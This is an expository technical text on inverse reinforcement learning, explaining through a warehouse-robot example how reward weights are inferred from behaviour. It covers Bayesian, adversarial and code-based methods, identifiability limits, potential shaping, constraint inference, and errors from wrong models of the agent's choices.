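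Their own data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The model had 22 features for kinds of road and turn. On 7,403 trips held out from training, its most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the drivers covered, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route and 75.3% for a maximum-margin method. The improvement over the fastest route is modest, but the weights are easy to interpret because the researchers converted them into seconds of interstate driving. For example, each additional road segment counted against a route as much as 1.4 seconds of interstate driving, on top of the time spent driving along it.

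### A distribution over reward functions

All of these methods return one answer. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability distribution over reward functions, so an observer can see which weights the evidence has settled. The probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, if its reward function is R, is

P(a|s,R) = exp(αQ*(s,a,R)) / Z

Q* is the return from taking the action and then behaving optimally, and α measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. Multiplying these probabilities over all the recorded actions, and by a prior (how plausible each reward function was beforehand), gives the posterior distribution, up to a constant.

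Nobody can compute the posterior probability of every possible reward function, so an algorithm called PolicyWalk draws samples. It starts from a random reward function and proposes a small change. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior probability, and it accepts any other change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. Over a long run, it visits each region of reward functions roughly in proportion to that region's posterior probability. It saves time by recomputing the optimal policy only when a change in the rewards has made the current one suboptimal. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a successor called ValueWalk and compares it with PolicyWalk on control tasks.

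Suppose the samples put the robot's collision weight anywhere between −12 and −3. The observer could then be confident that the weight is negative, but not about how long a detour the robot would accept to avoid a collision. Ramachandran and Amir recommend summarising the samples by their average, because the single most probable reward function may be unrepresentative when the distribution has several peaks. But the average has the same weakness in that case, just as it would have matched neither of the two lineages of prey, so it's safer to look at the samples themselves.

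The prior also matters. Ng and Russell's method is a special case in which the observer knows the whole policy, uses a prior that most rewards are near zero, and reports only the most probable rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents whose rewards they knew. They trained some of these agents by trial and error and stopped before the policy was optimal. In worlds of 10 to 1,000 situations, their method with a uniform prior inferred rewards substantially closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did. This test is closer to checking a trained agent than copying a human driver is. However, it only measured how well the method recovers the training reward from agents that had more or less learned to maximise it, and didn't include an agent that had learned a different aim.

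The action-by-action choice model differs from Ziebart and colleagues' in a way that affects the weights. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first turn. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives a quarter to each of the two routes that share a turn and half to the other. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a flaw, but an agent that picks at random between equally good turns would behave that way.

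### Training an imitator against a judge

Both the expected feature totals and Q* take a lot of computing in a large world, and someone has to choose the features. Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, uses neural networks for both jobs. It trains an imitator alongside a discriminator, a network that judges whether a move came from the original agent or the imitator. The discriminator has a particular form:

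D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π is the imitator's probability of the action, and f is a learned score. If exp(f) is 0.3 and the imitator takes the action 10% of the time, D is 0.75, so the action probably came from the original agent. The imitator then trains on rewards from the discriminator and takes the action more often. When it takes the action 30% of the time, D is 0.5, so the action is equally likely to have come from either agent.

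The score has two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to capture the reward, and h captures how promising a situation is, so that g doesn't have to include it. Both are usually neural networks, so the method returns another network that the observer still needs a way to read.

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022) used this method to explain a trained language model that summarised news articles. Its training reward was ROUGE, a score for how much a summary overlaps with one that a person wrote. They trained an imitator and a discriminator on the model's summaries, then averaged the discriminator's rewards by part of speech. Possessive wh-pronouns ("whose") had the highest average reward, followed by other possessive pronouns. They concluded that the model prefers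 pronouns to nouns. A word's reward depended most on how often the word appeared (a normalised mutual information score of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no dependence), then on its length (0.24) and part of speech (0.20).

The imitator learned only from the discriminator's rewards, so its summaries give some idea of how much those rewards captured. On ROUGE-1, which counts single-word matches, the original model scored 42.80 and the imitator 14.21. Xie and colleagues describe this as typical of such methods, but in simulated robot control, at least, the methods often do much better, as figures later in this section show.

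Either the discriminator's rewards left out most of what made the original summaries good, or the rewards were fine and the imitator failed to learn from them. The scores don't show which. To find out, one could freeze the discriminator and train a new model on its rewards for longer, or check whether the discriminator ranks the original model's summaries above altered versions. Without such tests, the explanation describes a reward function that has only been shown to produce poor summaries.

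There are also reasons to doubt the conclusion about pronouns. The formula for D gives a move a higher score if the imitator rarely makes it, so "whose" may have scored well because the imitator had not learned to use it. The actual training reward was overlap with a reference summary. None of the three word properties could express that, so the analysis could not have found it even with a perfect discriminator.

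### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) avoids the unreadable network by having a language model write the reward function as a short Python program. For the warehouse robot, the program might return 10 at the bay and subtract 4 for a collision and 1 for each step. Unlike a list of weights, it could also contain conditions, such as penalising collisions only when the robot is carrying something.

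The language model receives some of the expert's runs alongside random ones and writes a first batch of reward programs. A fitness score based on the adversarial IRL discriminator measures how well each program gives high rewards to the expert's situations and low rewards to the others. The language model then revises the fitter programs using cases they got wrong, and the best ones are kept for the next round. Finally, an agent trains on the best program, and its runs are added to the negative examples. This exposes programs that give high rewards to an agent that doesn't behave like the expert. The cycle then repeats.

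Sapora and colleagues compared agents trained on these programs with agents trained on the true reward, in four simulated robot bodies. The table gives average returns under the true reward. The GRACE column shows results with the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the last column shows results for adversarial IRL with 200 expert runs.

| | True reward | GRACE | Adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106 | 2,028 |
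| Walker | 2,675 | 2,229 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 6,085 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,512 |

Readable rewards can lead to behaviour nearly as good as the original, although recovering each one took about 2,000 calls to a language model. The adversarial IRL agents reached between 69% and 101% of the return from the true reward, while the imitator of the summarisation model reached a third of the original's score. The tasks are very different, but the gap in the summarisation experiment looks large even for the method it used.

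Two features of GRACE could hide an unintended aim from an observer. First, the language model was trained on a lot of text about robots, so it may write the reward that people normally want for a walking robot even if this one has learned something else. Sapora and colleagues withheld task descriptions and included three new levels in their maze experiments, which reduces the problem of memorised answers but doesn't remove the model's bias towards typical rewards. Second, in an optional cleaning step, the language model keeps the expert's situations that solve the task and treats the rest as negative examples. This helps when the expert is clumsy, but with a suspect agent it could discard the behaviour that reveals the unintended aim.

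### Agents that are still learning

A finished agent shows only a narrow range of behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver who is learning a new circuit and whose mistakes reveal how they respond to dangers that an expert never meets. The paper's method infers reward weights from how a policy changes during training.

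They assume that the learner follows the policy gradient, so each update changes its network weights θ by

Δθ = α(∇μ)w

The matrix ∇μ gives the effect of each network weight on each feature expectation, and α is the learning rate. An observer who can measure Δθ and ∇μ can solve for the reward weights w by least squares, choosing the w that best predicts all the observed updates.

Suppose a robot has two network weights and a learning rate of 0.1. Increasing the first network weight by one unit would remove 2 collisions and add 1 step, and increasing the second by one unit would remove 3 steps. In one update, the first rises by 0.7 and the second by 0.3. The second change implies a reward weight of −1 on steps, since 0.3 = 0.1 × (−3) × (−1). The first change then gives 0.7 = 0.1 × (−2c − 1), so the reward weight on collisions, c, is −4. Once the policy is optimal, however, the gradient is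 zero and the updates carry no information.

If the observer has only recordings of runs from each stage of training, the method, called LOGEL, first estimates the policy at each stage by fitting a network to the recorded actions. It then alternates between estimating the learning rates and estimating the reward weights. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues assumed that the learner improves at every step. LOGEL depends less on this assumption, but errors in estimating the gradient limit its accuracy, however many updates the observer sees.

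These weights describe the training reward, which drives the updates, but a developer usually wants to know what the agent has learned to aim at. If the bay is the only red object on the floor, a robot rewarded for reaching the bay could learn to seek red things, and the weights would still describe a reward for reaching the bay. The method would be most useful to someone watching another organisation's agent, or to a developer whose training reward is a neural network that nobody can read.

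### What access to the agent adds

Most of these methods have little data to work with, because human demonstrators get tired. Abbeel and Ng prove a bound on how many runs are enough. With 15 features, about 19,000 runs give 95% confidence that the copy's return is within a tenth of the largest possible. This is a worst case, and in practice two minutes of driving were enough to imitate each style. But a simulated agent may complete 19,000 runs in an afternoon, and the observer can always collect more.

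An observer can also choose where each run begins. The middle-lane driver's preference between the verge and the other lanes was poorly determined because it rarely affected the driving. With a trained agent, one could start the car in the right lane beside a blocked middle lane, and repeat this with traffic in different places. But the agent may never have met such a situation in training, and its response might then not reflect any preference.

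Finally, the observer can read the agent's exact action probabilities. When the warehouse robot stands where the two routes divide, its network might give the detour a probability of 73%. Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds gives the difference in return between the routes, 0.97. Estimating the same probability to within two percentage points by counting choices would take about 2,000 runs. Exact probabilities are even more useful for rare actions, since an action with a one-in-a-million chance, such as driving into a crate, would probably never appear in a record of runs.

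Changing the rules of the simulation doesn't solve the problem, because the trained robot keeps the same policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that, for agents that keep some randomness in their choices, observing the same reward pursued in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. But their result requires a policy suited to each environment, and if the observer makes the warehouse floor slippery, the robot still follows the policy it learned on a dry one. To get a second policy, someone would have to train a second robot on the slippery floor. The weights inferred from the two robots would then describe the reward used to train them, which the first robot may never have adopted as its aim.

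## Why different weights fit the same behaviour

The warehouse robot again has two routes, this time without discounting to keep the numbers round. The short route takes 4 steps and hits one crate. The long route takes 6 steps and hits none. Both end at the loading bay and earn the same points there, so the arrival weight can't affect the choice, and nobody could infer it from the robot's choices on this floor.

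Suppose the robot's true weights are −1 per step and −4 per collision. The short route returns −8 and the long one −6. Under Boltzmann choice, a difference of 2 gives the long route odds of e² to 1, so the robot takes it 88% of the time.

### One equation, two weights

An observer who records enough runs learns the 88%, and the logarithm of the odds gives back the difference of 2. In terms of the weights, this means

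2 × (step weight) − (collision weight) = 2

More runs will measure the 2 more precisely, but they won't supply a second equation. Many pairs of weights satisfy this one:

| Step weight | Collision weight | Return, short route | Return, long route | Long route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | −8 | −6 | 88% |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 88% |
| +1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 88% |

A robot with weights of +1 for driving and 0 for hitting crates gets no penalty for a collision. It takes the longer route because it is rewarded for driving, and it misses the crate only because that route happens to be clear. Weights of +2 and +2 fit the same behaviour just as well, but they would also reward the robot for collisions.

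A fitting method still returns a single answer. If the maximum-entropy update from the previous section starts with both weights at zero, the model predicts an even split between the routes, which averages 5 steps and 0.5 collisions per run. The recorded runs average 5.76 steps and 0.12 collisions, so the first update raises the step weight and lowers the collision weight by half as much. Every later update keeps this proportion, because the model can only shift runs between the two routes, which always exchanges one collision for two steps. The weights move in a straight line from zero until they satisfy the equation, at +0.8 and −0.4.

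The step weight now has the wrong sign and the collision penalty is a tenth of its true size, but the predicted behaviour is exactly right. The result also depends on where the fit starts. An observer who starts from −1 and −4 will end there, since those weights already fit. Anyone who starts from the intended weights would therefore get them back unchanged, even if the robot's real weights were +1 and 0. Starting from zero leads to the smallest weights that fit, and a trained robot has no particular reason to have those.

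### A second maze

Now build another floor with a 4-step route and a 6-step route, both clear. The difference in return is simply twice the step weight, so the candidates disagree:

| Step weight | Collision weight | Long route chosen on the clear floor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | 12% |
| 0 | −2 | 50% |
| +0.8 | −0.4 | 83% |
| +1 | 0 | 88% |

If the robot takes the long route 12% of the time, the step weight must be −1, and the equation from the original floor then gives a collision weight of −4. Twenty runs would usually rule out the robot that is rewarded for driving around.

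Some new floors would not have helped tell the candidates apart. If the robot had to choose between a 4-step route with two crates and a clear 8-step route, the difference in return would be 4 × (step weight) − 2 × (collision weight). This is the original equation doubled, so every candidate predicts 98%. In general, each pair of routes gives one equation whose coefficients are the differences in feature totals, and the observer needs as many independent equations as there are weights. The observer can check this with pencil and paper before running the robot.

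The calculation assumes that the same weights govern the robot on both floors. A robot with separate habits for cluttered and clear floors could also give 88% and 12%, even if those habits had no weights in common.

### Changing the scale or adding a constant

The equations also assume that one unit of return changes the log odds by exactly 1. If the robot instead multiplies every return by some β before choosing, weights of −1 and −4 with β = 1 give the same behaviour on any floor as weights of −10 and −40 with β = 0.1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences, makes the general point that a change of scale leaves behaviour the same if the noise in the choices changes with it.

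This ambiguity in scale is mostly harmless, since the ratio of the weights stays the same, but it makes agents harder to compare. If a robot's fitted weights double after further training, it may care more about everything or just choose more consistently, and we can't tell which from its runs.

According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, adding a constant to every reward is safe only when something controls the length of the runs. Nothing controls it here, so adding 2 points per step changes how the robot behaves. The step weight goes from −1 to +1, while the collision weight stays at −4. The long route's advantage in return rises from 2 to 6, and the robot takes that route 99.8% of the time instead of 88%. If every run lasted exactly ten steps, and the robot kept earning the constant while parked at the bay, both routes would gain 20 points and the robot's choices would stay the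 same. In a task of fixed length, then, the sign of a reward that the agent gets on every step is arbitrary.

### Rewards that cancel along the way

There is a much larger family of changes that leave behaviour alone. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation, with zero wherever a run ends. Then replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

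This is potential shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, trace to work by Ng and others in 1999. Over a whole run, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total reward for every route from the same starting point therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the choice between routes stays the same.

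For example, suppose the square with the crate has a potential of 4 and every other square has a potential of 0, again without discounting. Driving into the crate used to earn −5 (the step plus the collision), but now earns −5 + 4 = −1, the same as any other step. Driving off that square now earns −1 − 4 = −5. The short route still returns −8. Someone reading the new rewards would conclude that the robot aims to avoid driving away from crates but not driving into them, and no record of its runs on this floor could disprove that.

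Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this also holds when the robot chooses action by action. Shaping changes the value of every action in a given situation by the same amount, and a Boltzmann policy depends only on the differences between those values. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) attributes the ambiguity to the same cause. Kang also cites a converse that the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002: if two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann policy, with the same rules of movement and discount factor, they differ only by a potential.

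Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, express this as a formula. Choose any value function v you like. Exactly one reward function gives the agent both its observed policy and that value function:

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next situations)

Here λ is the noisiness of the agent's choices, the inverse of β. On a 16-by-16 grid with four moves per square, for example, the reward function has 1,024 numbers. The policy provides only 768 independent numbers, because the four probabilities on each square must add up to 1, so 256 degrees of freedom in the reward remain undetermined, one per square.

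Setting v to zero everywhere gives an odd but valid solution in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. At the fork, the robot would get −0.13 for turning towards the long route, −2.13 for turning towards the short one, and zero afterwards. This reward fits the behaviour exactly but only restates the policy, like the reward function one can always write for a bottle cap.

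An observer who uses a short list of features avoids most of this. Weights on steps and collisions cannot express a penalty for leaving a crate's square. But an ordinary-looking feature can reintroduce shaping. Designers often reward progress, the reduction in distance to the goal on each step. Without discounting, total progress equals the starting distance on every route that reaches the bay. Progress weights of 0 and 50 therefore fit any record of completed runs equally well.

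### Attempts to settle the potential

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each situation. Kang gives the example of a classic study of when to replace bus engines, in which the researcher sets the payoff from replacing the engine in advance. Once those values are set, the policy determines all the other rewards.

Kang calls this a normalisation because it doesn't rule out any pattern of behaviour, but it can badly distort the reward values. Suppose a robot loses 4 points for each step that it begins on an oily patch, even if it stands still, and nothing elsewhere. If an observer sets the reward for standing still to 0 everywhere, then with a discount factor of 0.9 they will infer that the robot loses 36 points for driving onto the patch and gains 36 for driving off it. Both sets of rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, driving onto the patch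 and off again on the next step has the same total under each, since −36 + 0.9 × 36 = 0.9 × (−4). But the observer would report a penalty nine times too large, along with a reward for leaving that the robot never had.

Adversarial IRL instead relies on training to separate the reward part g of its score from the potential part h. Kang shows that this guarantees little. If training converges exactly and each action has only one possible outcome, the score equals log π(a|s), which an observer with access to the network can already read off. g recovers the true reward only if the reward depends only on the situation, each action has only one possible outcome, the situations connect in the right way, the data cover them, and training converges exactly. If any of these conditions fails, the potential is again undetermined. A reward for picking something up rather than driving past it depends on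 the action, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues' result about two environments comes from comparing two formulas for the same reward. Suppose two robots pursue one reward function on 16-by-16 grids where their wheels slip differently. Each robot's policy gives a formula for the reward that includes that robot's unknown value function. Setting the formulas equal gives one equation for each square and move, or 1,024 equations in 512 unknowns. If the two environments are different enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

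"Different enough" was hard to check in the original statement, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The equations must have rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of situations, so the grid needs 511 independent equations. The coefficients depend only on the rules of movement and the discount factors, so the observer can check the rank before training either robot.

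The two mazes above count as one environment in this sense, because the rules of movement are the same in both and the robot has a single policy for both. The second maze helped because the same two weights had to fit both choices. Rolland and colleagues also give a version of their condition for linear rewards, and note that having fewer features makes the reward easier to identify.

A smaller set can also make a wrong answer look certain. An observer who had only the original floor and left steps off the list would solve −(collision weight) = 2. The only solution is −2, which is half the true penalty.

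Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards can't be identified however many agents one observes. This happens whenever the world contains something, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else, including what the agent does. A robot that gets a point for every sunny hour behaves exactly like one that doesn't, because it can't affect the sun. We can predict either robot's behaviour without knowing about that reward, but only until the robot gains control of the rewarded feature. If the reward were for warehouse lighting, for example, we would need to know about it once someone connected the robot to the switches.

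### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer for that purpose. They work out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged, and which changes don't affect each use.

One of these changes is to the probabilities of a move's outcomes. Suppose a move on a slippery floor ends in a collision half the time. A reward of −4 for a collision and 0 for a miss averages −2, as does a reward of 0 for a collision and −4 for a miss. Both rewards give the robot the same policy and action values, so neither can be used to tell the rewards apart. If someone dries the floor, so that the same move ends in a collision only 10% of the time, the averages become −0.4 and −3.6. A robot with the collision penalty would now be more likely to make the move, and a robot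 with the penalty for missing would avoid it. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity leaves the inferred reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new rules of movement differ from the old. The proof requires the reward to depend on how a move turns out, as a collision penalty does.

| Use of the inferred reward | Rescaling | Potential shaping | Shifting reward between chance outcomes |
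|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy in the same world | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Predict how often a Boltzmann chooser takes each action there | harmless only if β changes too | harmless | harmless |
| Find the best policy under new rules of movement | harmless | harmless | harmful |
| Compare the weights with an intention | harmless, since only ratios matter | harmful | harmful |

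The last row applies their test to checking an agent's aims. It is the most demanding use in the table.

An observer learns less from perfect behaviour than from noisy behaviour. If the robot always took the better route, the observer would have only an inequality, as in Ng and Russell's method. Because the robot hits the crate in 12% of runs, the observer has an equation instead. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when people compare pairs of runs. Flawless judgements show only which run is better, so the observer needs noisy ones to infer by how much. Learning more from noisy data depends on the noise following the Boltzmann formula.

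### Features that rise and fall together

On the original floor, every extra step came with one fewer collision, so the two features were impossible to separate. Real data usually have a milder form of this problem. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated robot that should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. Its reward function has three features: being in the white area, being in the grey area and picking up a piece of trash.

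The data were three comparisons, each between two runs that a person had steered. The preferred run collected trash in the first comparison, stayed out of the grey area in the second, and did both in the third. But the trash lies in the white area, and time spent in the grey area reduces time in the white area. A preference for the white area could therefore explain much of what the person meant to teach about trash.

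Javed and colleagues drew 20 reward functions from the posterior distribution. In the set from one random seed, reward functions that gave white floor a high weight tended to give trash a low or negative one (correlation −0.46). We would expect a negative correlation when two features rise together, since raising one weight makes up for lowering the other. In the two-route example, one feature rises as the other falls, so the candidate weights rise together, from −1 and −4 to +1 and 0.

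They then trained robots on the inferred rewards and measured what happened in episodes of 100 steps:

| Reward used for training | Trash collected | Steps in the grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Single best-fitting weights | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Average of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Whole posterior, with extra attention to bad cases | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The best-fitting weights put heavy emphasis on trash and a small positive weight on white floor. That small weight was enough to spoil the result, because a robot can collect it on every step by staying put. The average gave trash and white floor about equal weight. The approach in the last row, which the paper calls PG-BROIL, did better because some of the sampled reward functions penalised white floor, so loitering there looked risky. (The figures are for the best of several settings of how cautious to be.)

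Looking at one weight at a time can mislead someone checking an agent. The separate ranges for white floor and trash could both look reasonably favourable even though the evidence supports one or the other. A scatter plot of the two weights would show this trade-off. To tell which feature the agent favours, the observer needs runs in which the two occur separately, such as one where a robot loiters on white floor and ignores the trash.

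Sometimes the data contain no information about a feature. In another experiment, Javed and colleagues inferred rewards for a robot arm from comparisons between runs in which the arm never entered a certain red region. The sampled weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1, the full range available. Yet the region's weight was positive in both the best-fitting weights and the average, and arms trained on them spent 28.4 and 13.5 steps per episode there when it lay near their path. Someone who saw only one of these weights would have concluded that the agent favoured the region. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, for Boltzmann choosers, the rewards that stay undetermined, apart from shaping, are those on events the policy never produces.

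### Penalties and prohibitions

Suppose the robot takes the long route in all 100 recorded runs, never hitting a crate, and the observer already knows that its step weight is −1. A collision weight of −4 would produce such a record about three times in a million. At −5.5 the chance is about 5%, and at −50 or −5,000 it is practically 100%. The record therefore gives a lower bound of around 5.5 on the size of the penalty, but no upper bound.

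Even 10,000 runs without a collision would raise the lower bound on the penalty only to about 10. Lengthening the detour around the crate raises it faster. If the clear route takes 20 steps instead of 6 and the robot still chooses it in all 100 runs, the penalty must be at least about 19.5. If the robot starts driving through the crate when the detour reaches a certain length, the observer can work out the penalty from that length.

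Perhaps the robot never collides because it treats collisions as forbidden. The difference between a prohibition and a penalty matters if the designers wanted a prohibition, since a robot with a collision penalty of 50 will look obedient until a detour would reduce its reward by more than 50. No finite weight can express a prohibition, so some researchers infer hard limits separately.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, assume that the observer knows the reward and wants to find the agent's limits. They argue that if an agent behaves optimally within its limits, any path that would have earned more must break one of them, because otherwise the agent would have taken it. For example, if the known reward is −1 per step with no collision penalty, and a robot always drives 6 steps when 4 would do,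 the 4-step route must break one of the robot's limits.

To use this, they first train a model of how the agent's actions change its situation. They then make small random changes to the recorded actions, use the model to predict where these would lead, and keep the variations that would have earned more reward. A neural network learns to mark the situations these variations lead to as forbidden and the recorded situations as allowed. Collecting the data doesn't require putting a robot in danger. On four simulated navigation tasks, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is perfect. An earlier method, which also had access to runs that might break the limits, averaged 0.43.

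Applying this to a trained agent requires care, because the agent's behaviour may also fit a reward other than the one assumed. If the robot actually earns points for driving, the short route wouldn't have earned it more points, so the fact that it never took that route isn't evidence of a limit. The argument also assumes that the agent is optimal. If the robot never discovered a shortcut in training, that shortcut would look forbidden too.

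Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer reward weights and forbidden squares together. They extend the maximum-entropy model by assigning zero probability to any path through a forbidden square. Forbidding a square that no agent visited always improves the fit a little, because it makes the remaining paths more probable. The method therefore forbids a square only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. For the robot that took the long route in all 100 runs, with weights held at −1 and −4, forbidding the crate's square raises the average log-probability of a run from −0.13 to 0. The method would forbid the square at a threshold of 0.05 but leave the crate as a penalty at 0.5. Shah and colleagues tested both thresholds and others from 0.01 to 2.

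In the main demonstration, some simulated agents preferred grass, others preferred rocks, and none could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that no agent had visited. It cannot represent a rule that an agent usually follows, because a single recorded collision with a crate rules out any set of prohibitions that includes hitting that crate. If a robot hit a crate once in 10,000 runs, the method would therefore identify no rule against hitting it, and the robot's reluctance could appear only in the collision weight.

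## Errors from a wrong model of how the agent chooses

To infer reward weights, an observer has to assume how the agent turns rewards into choices. So far, the assumption has been that the agent knows where each option leads and always or usually picks the best one. If this is wrong, the fitting method still returns an answer. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, the reward implied by a wrong model is well defined but need not be the agent's own. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the agent's actual reward.

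### A robot that notices half the crates

The warehouse robot still chooses between a 4-step route with a crate on it and a clear 6-step route. Its weights are still −1 per step and −4 per collision, but now it detects the crate only half the time. When it does, it takes the long route 88% of the time, as before. When it doesn't, the short route looks clear, so it takes the long route only 12% of the time. Overall, it takes each route 50% of the time.

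Suppose an observer knows that the step weight is −1 and assumes that the robot sees perfectly. The observer would then take an even split between the two routes to mean that they are equally good. The long route has a total reward of −6, and the short one has −4 minus the collision penalty, so the observer infers a penalty of 2, half the true value. More runs would make the observer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

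The table repeats the calculation for robots with better and worse sight. All of them have a collision weight of −4.

| Crates noticed | Long route chosen | Inferred collision weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | −4 |
| 90% | 80% | −3.4 |
| 50% | 50% | −2 |
| 0% | 12% | 0 |

The last robot can't see crates at all, and the observer concludes that it doesn't care about hitting them. This mistake matters because a better camera would help a robot that can't see crates, but not one that is indifferent to them. An observer who doesn't know how well the robot sees can conclude only that the penalty is at least 2. Any larger penalty also fits the even split, if the robot notices somewhere between 43% and 100% of crates.

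Changing the length of the detour easily separates a robot that notices half the crates from one with perfect sight, but only if the step weight is known. With detours of 4, 6 and 8 steps, the robot that notices half the crates takes the detour 74%, 50% and 26% of the time. A robot with perfect sight and a penalty of 2 would take it 88%, 50% and 12% of the time. If the step weight is unknown, a robot with perfect sight, a step weight of −0.53 and a penalty of 1.05 fits the first robot's rates at all three lengths.

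A better test is to make the crate impossible to miss, for example by lighting it brightly. The robot with poor sight should then take the 6-step route 88% of the time, while a robot that already saw the crate should stay at 50%. Trying the light without a crate would help show whether the robot is reacting to the light itself.

False beliefs cause similar confusion. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who takes an unnecessarily long route to a vegetarian cafe. They may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the shorter route, or heading for a noodle shop that they didn't know was closed. The walk suggests that they like noodles if they thought the noodle shop was open, but it isn't evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

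Evans and colleagues infer preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, a person chooses doughnuts in two out of three episodes, but the model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the vegetarian cafe, because the pattern fits someone who gives in to temptation when a doughnut shop is close. A model that leaves out this weakness infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The method depends on having the right list of possible weaknesses. Evans and colleagues took theirs from research on people, but a trained network may go wrong in ways that psychologists have not described.

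### Separating the aim from the way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer could attribute all of an agent's behaviour to the way it chooses rather than to what it wants. They use "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

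Take the robot with perfect sight, which takes the long route 88% of the time on the floor with the crate and 12% of the time on the clear floor. At least three explanations fit:

- It favours higher returns, and its weights are −1 and −4.
- It is anti-rational, meaning that it favours lower returns, and its weights are +1 and +4.
- It has no reward at all and follows a fixed rule: 88% on one floor, 12% on the other.

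In the previous section, the observer could determine the weights from the clear floor because they assumed Boltzmann choice. Without that assumption, they couldn't determine the weights even after watching the robot on a thousand more floors. The two changes of sign in the second explanation cancel on every floor, and the fixed rule can be a list of what the robot does on each one.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't single out the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Adding one instruction to any such program, to apply the planner to the reward, produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The fixed-rule explanation consists of the policy plus a line that sets the reward to zero, so it is close to the minimum. The anti-rational explanation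 changes two signs in the intended one, which takes only a few characters, so it is about as simple. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, since the fixed rule runs as fast as the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for people, the intended explanation is more complicated than the fixed rule, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. This may not hold for a robot that actually plans with a few weights, but if the two explanations are even nearly tied in complexity, we can't reliably identify the intended one by choosing the simplest.

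Some of this ambiguity is only about labels. Route-planning software that minimises travel time is "anti-rational" if we call travel time its reward, but this misleads nobody. The three explanations also predict the same behaviour as long as the agent stays the same. The differences between them matter when someone changes the agent, as with the new camera, because predicting the effect requires knowing which behaviour came from the agent's aim and which from a limitation.

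The paper's answer is to add "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what others want and when those others are being irrational. For a trained robot, one might assume that it is competent and that its mistakes are random. But if the purpose is to find out whether the robot avoids crates, assuming that every collision was a mistake comes close to assuming that it does.

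Another option is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet. She may want to win money or to flatter her opponent by losing to him. If she wants to win, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants to lose, her program estimates that chance from her opponent's confident manner and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call, but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart if the variables mean what their names suggest. Developers can inspect every number in an artificial agent's network, which they can't do with a person's brain, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent.

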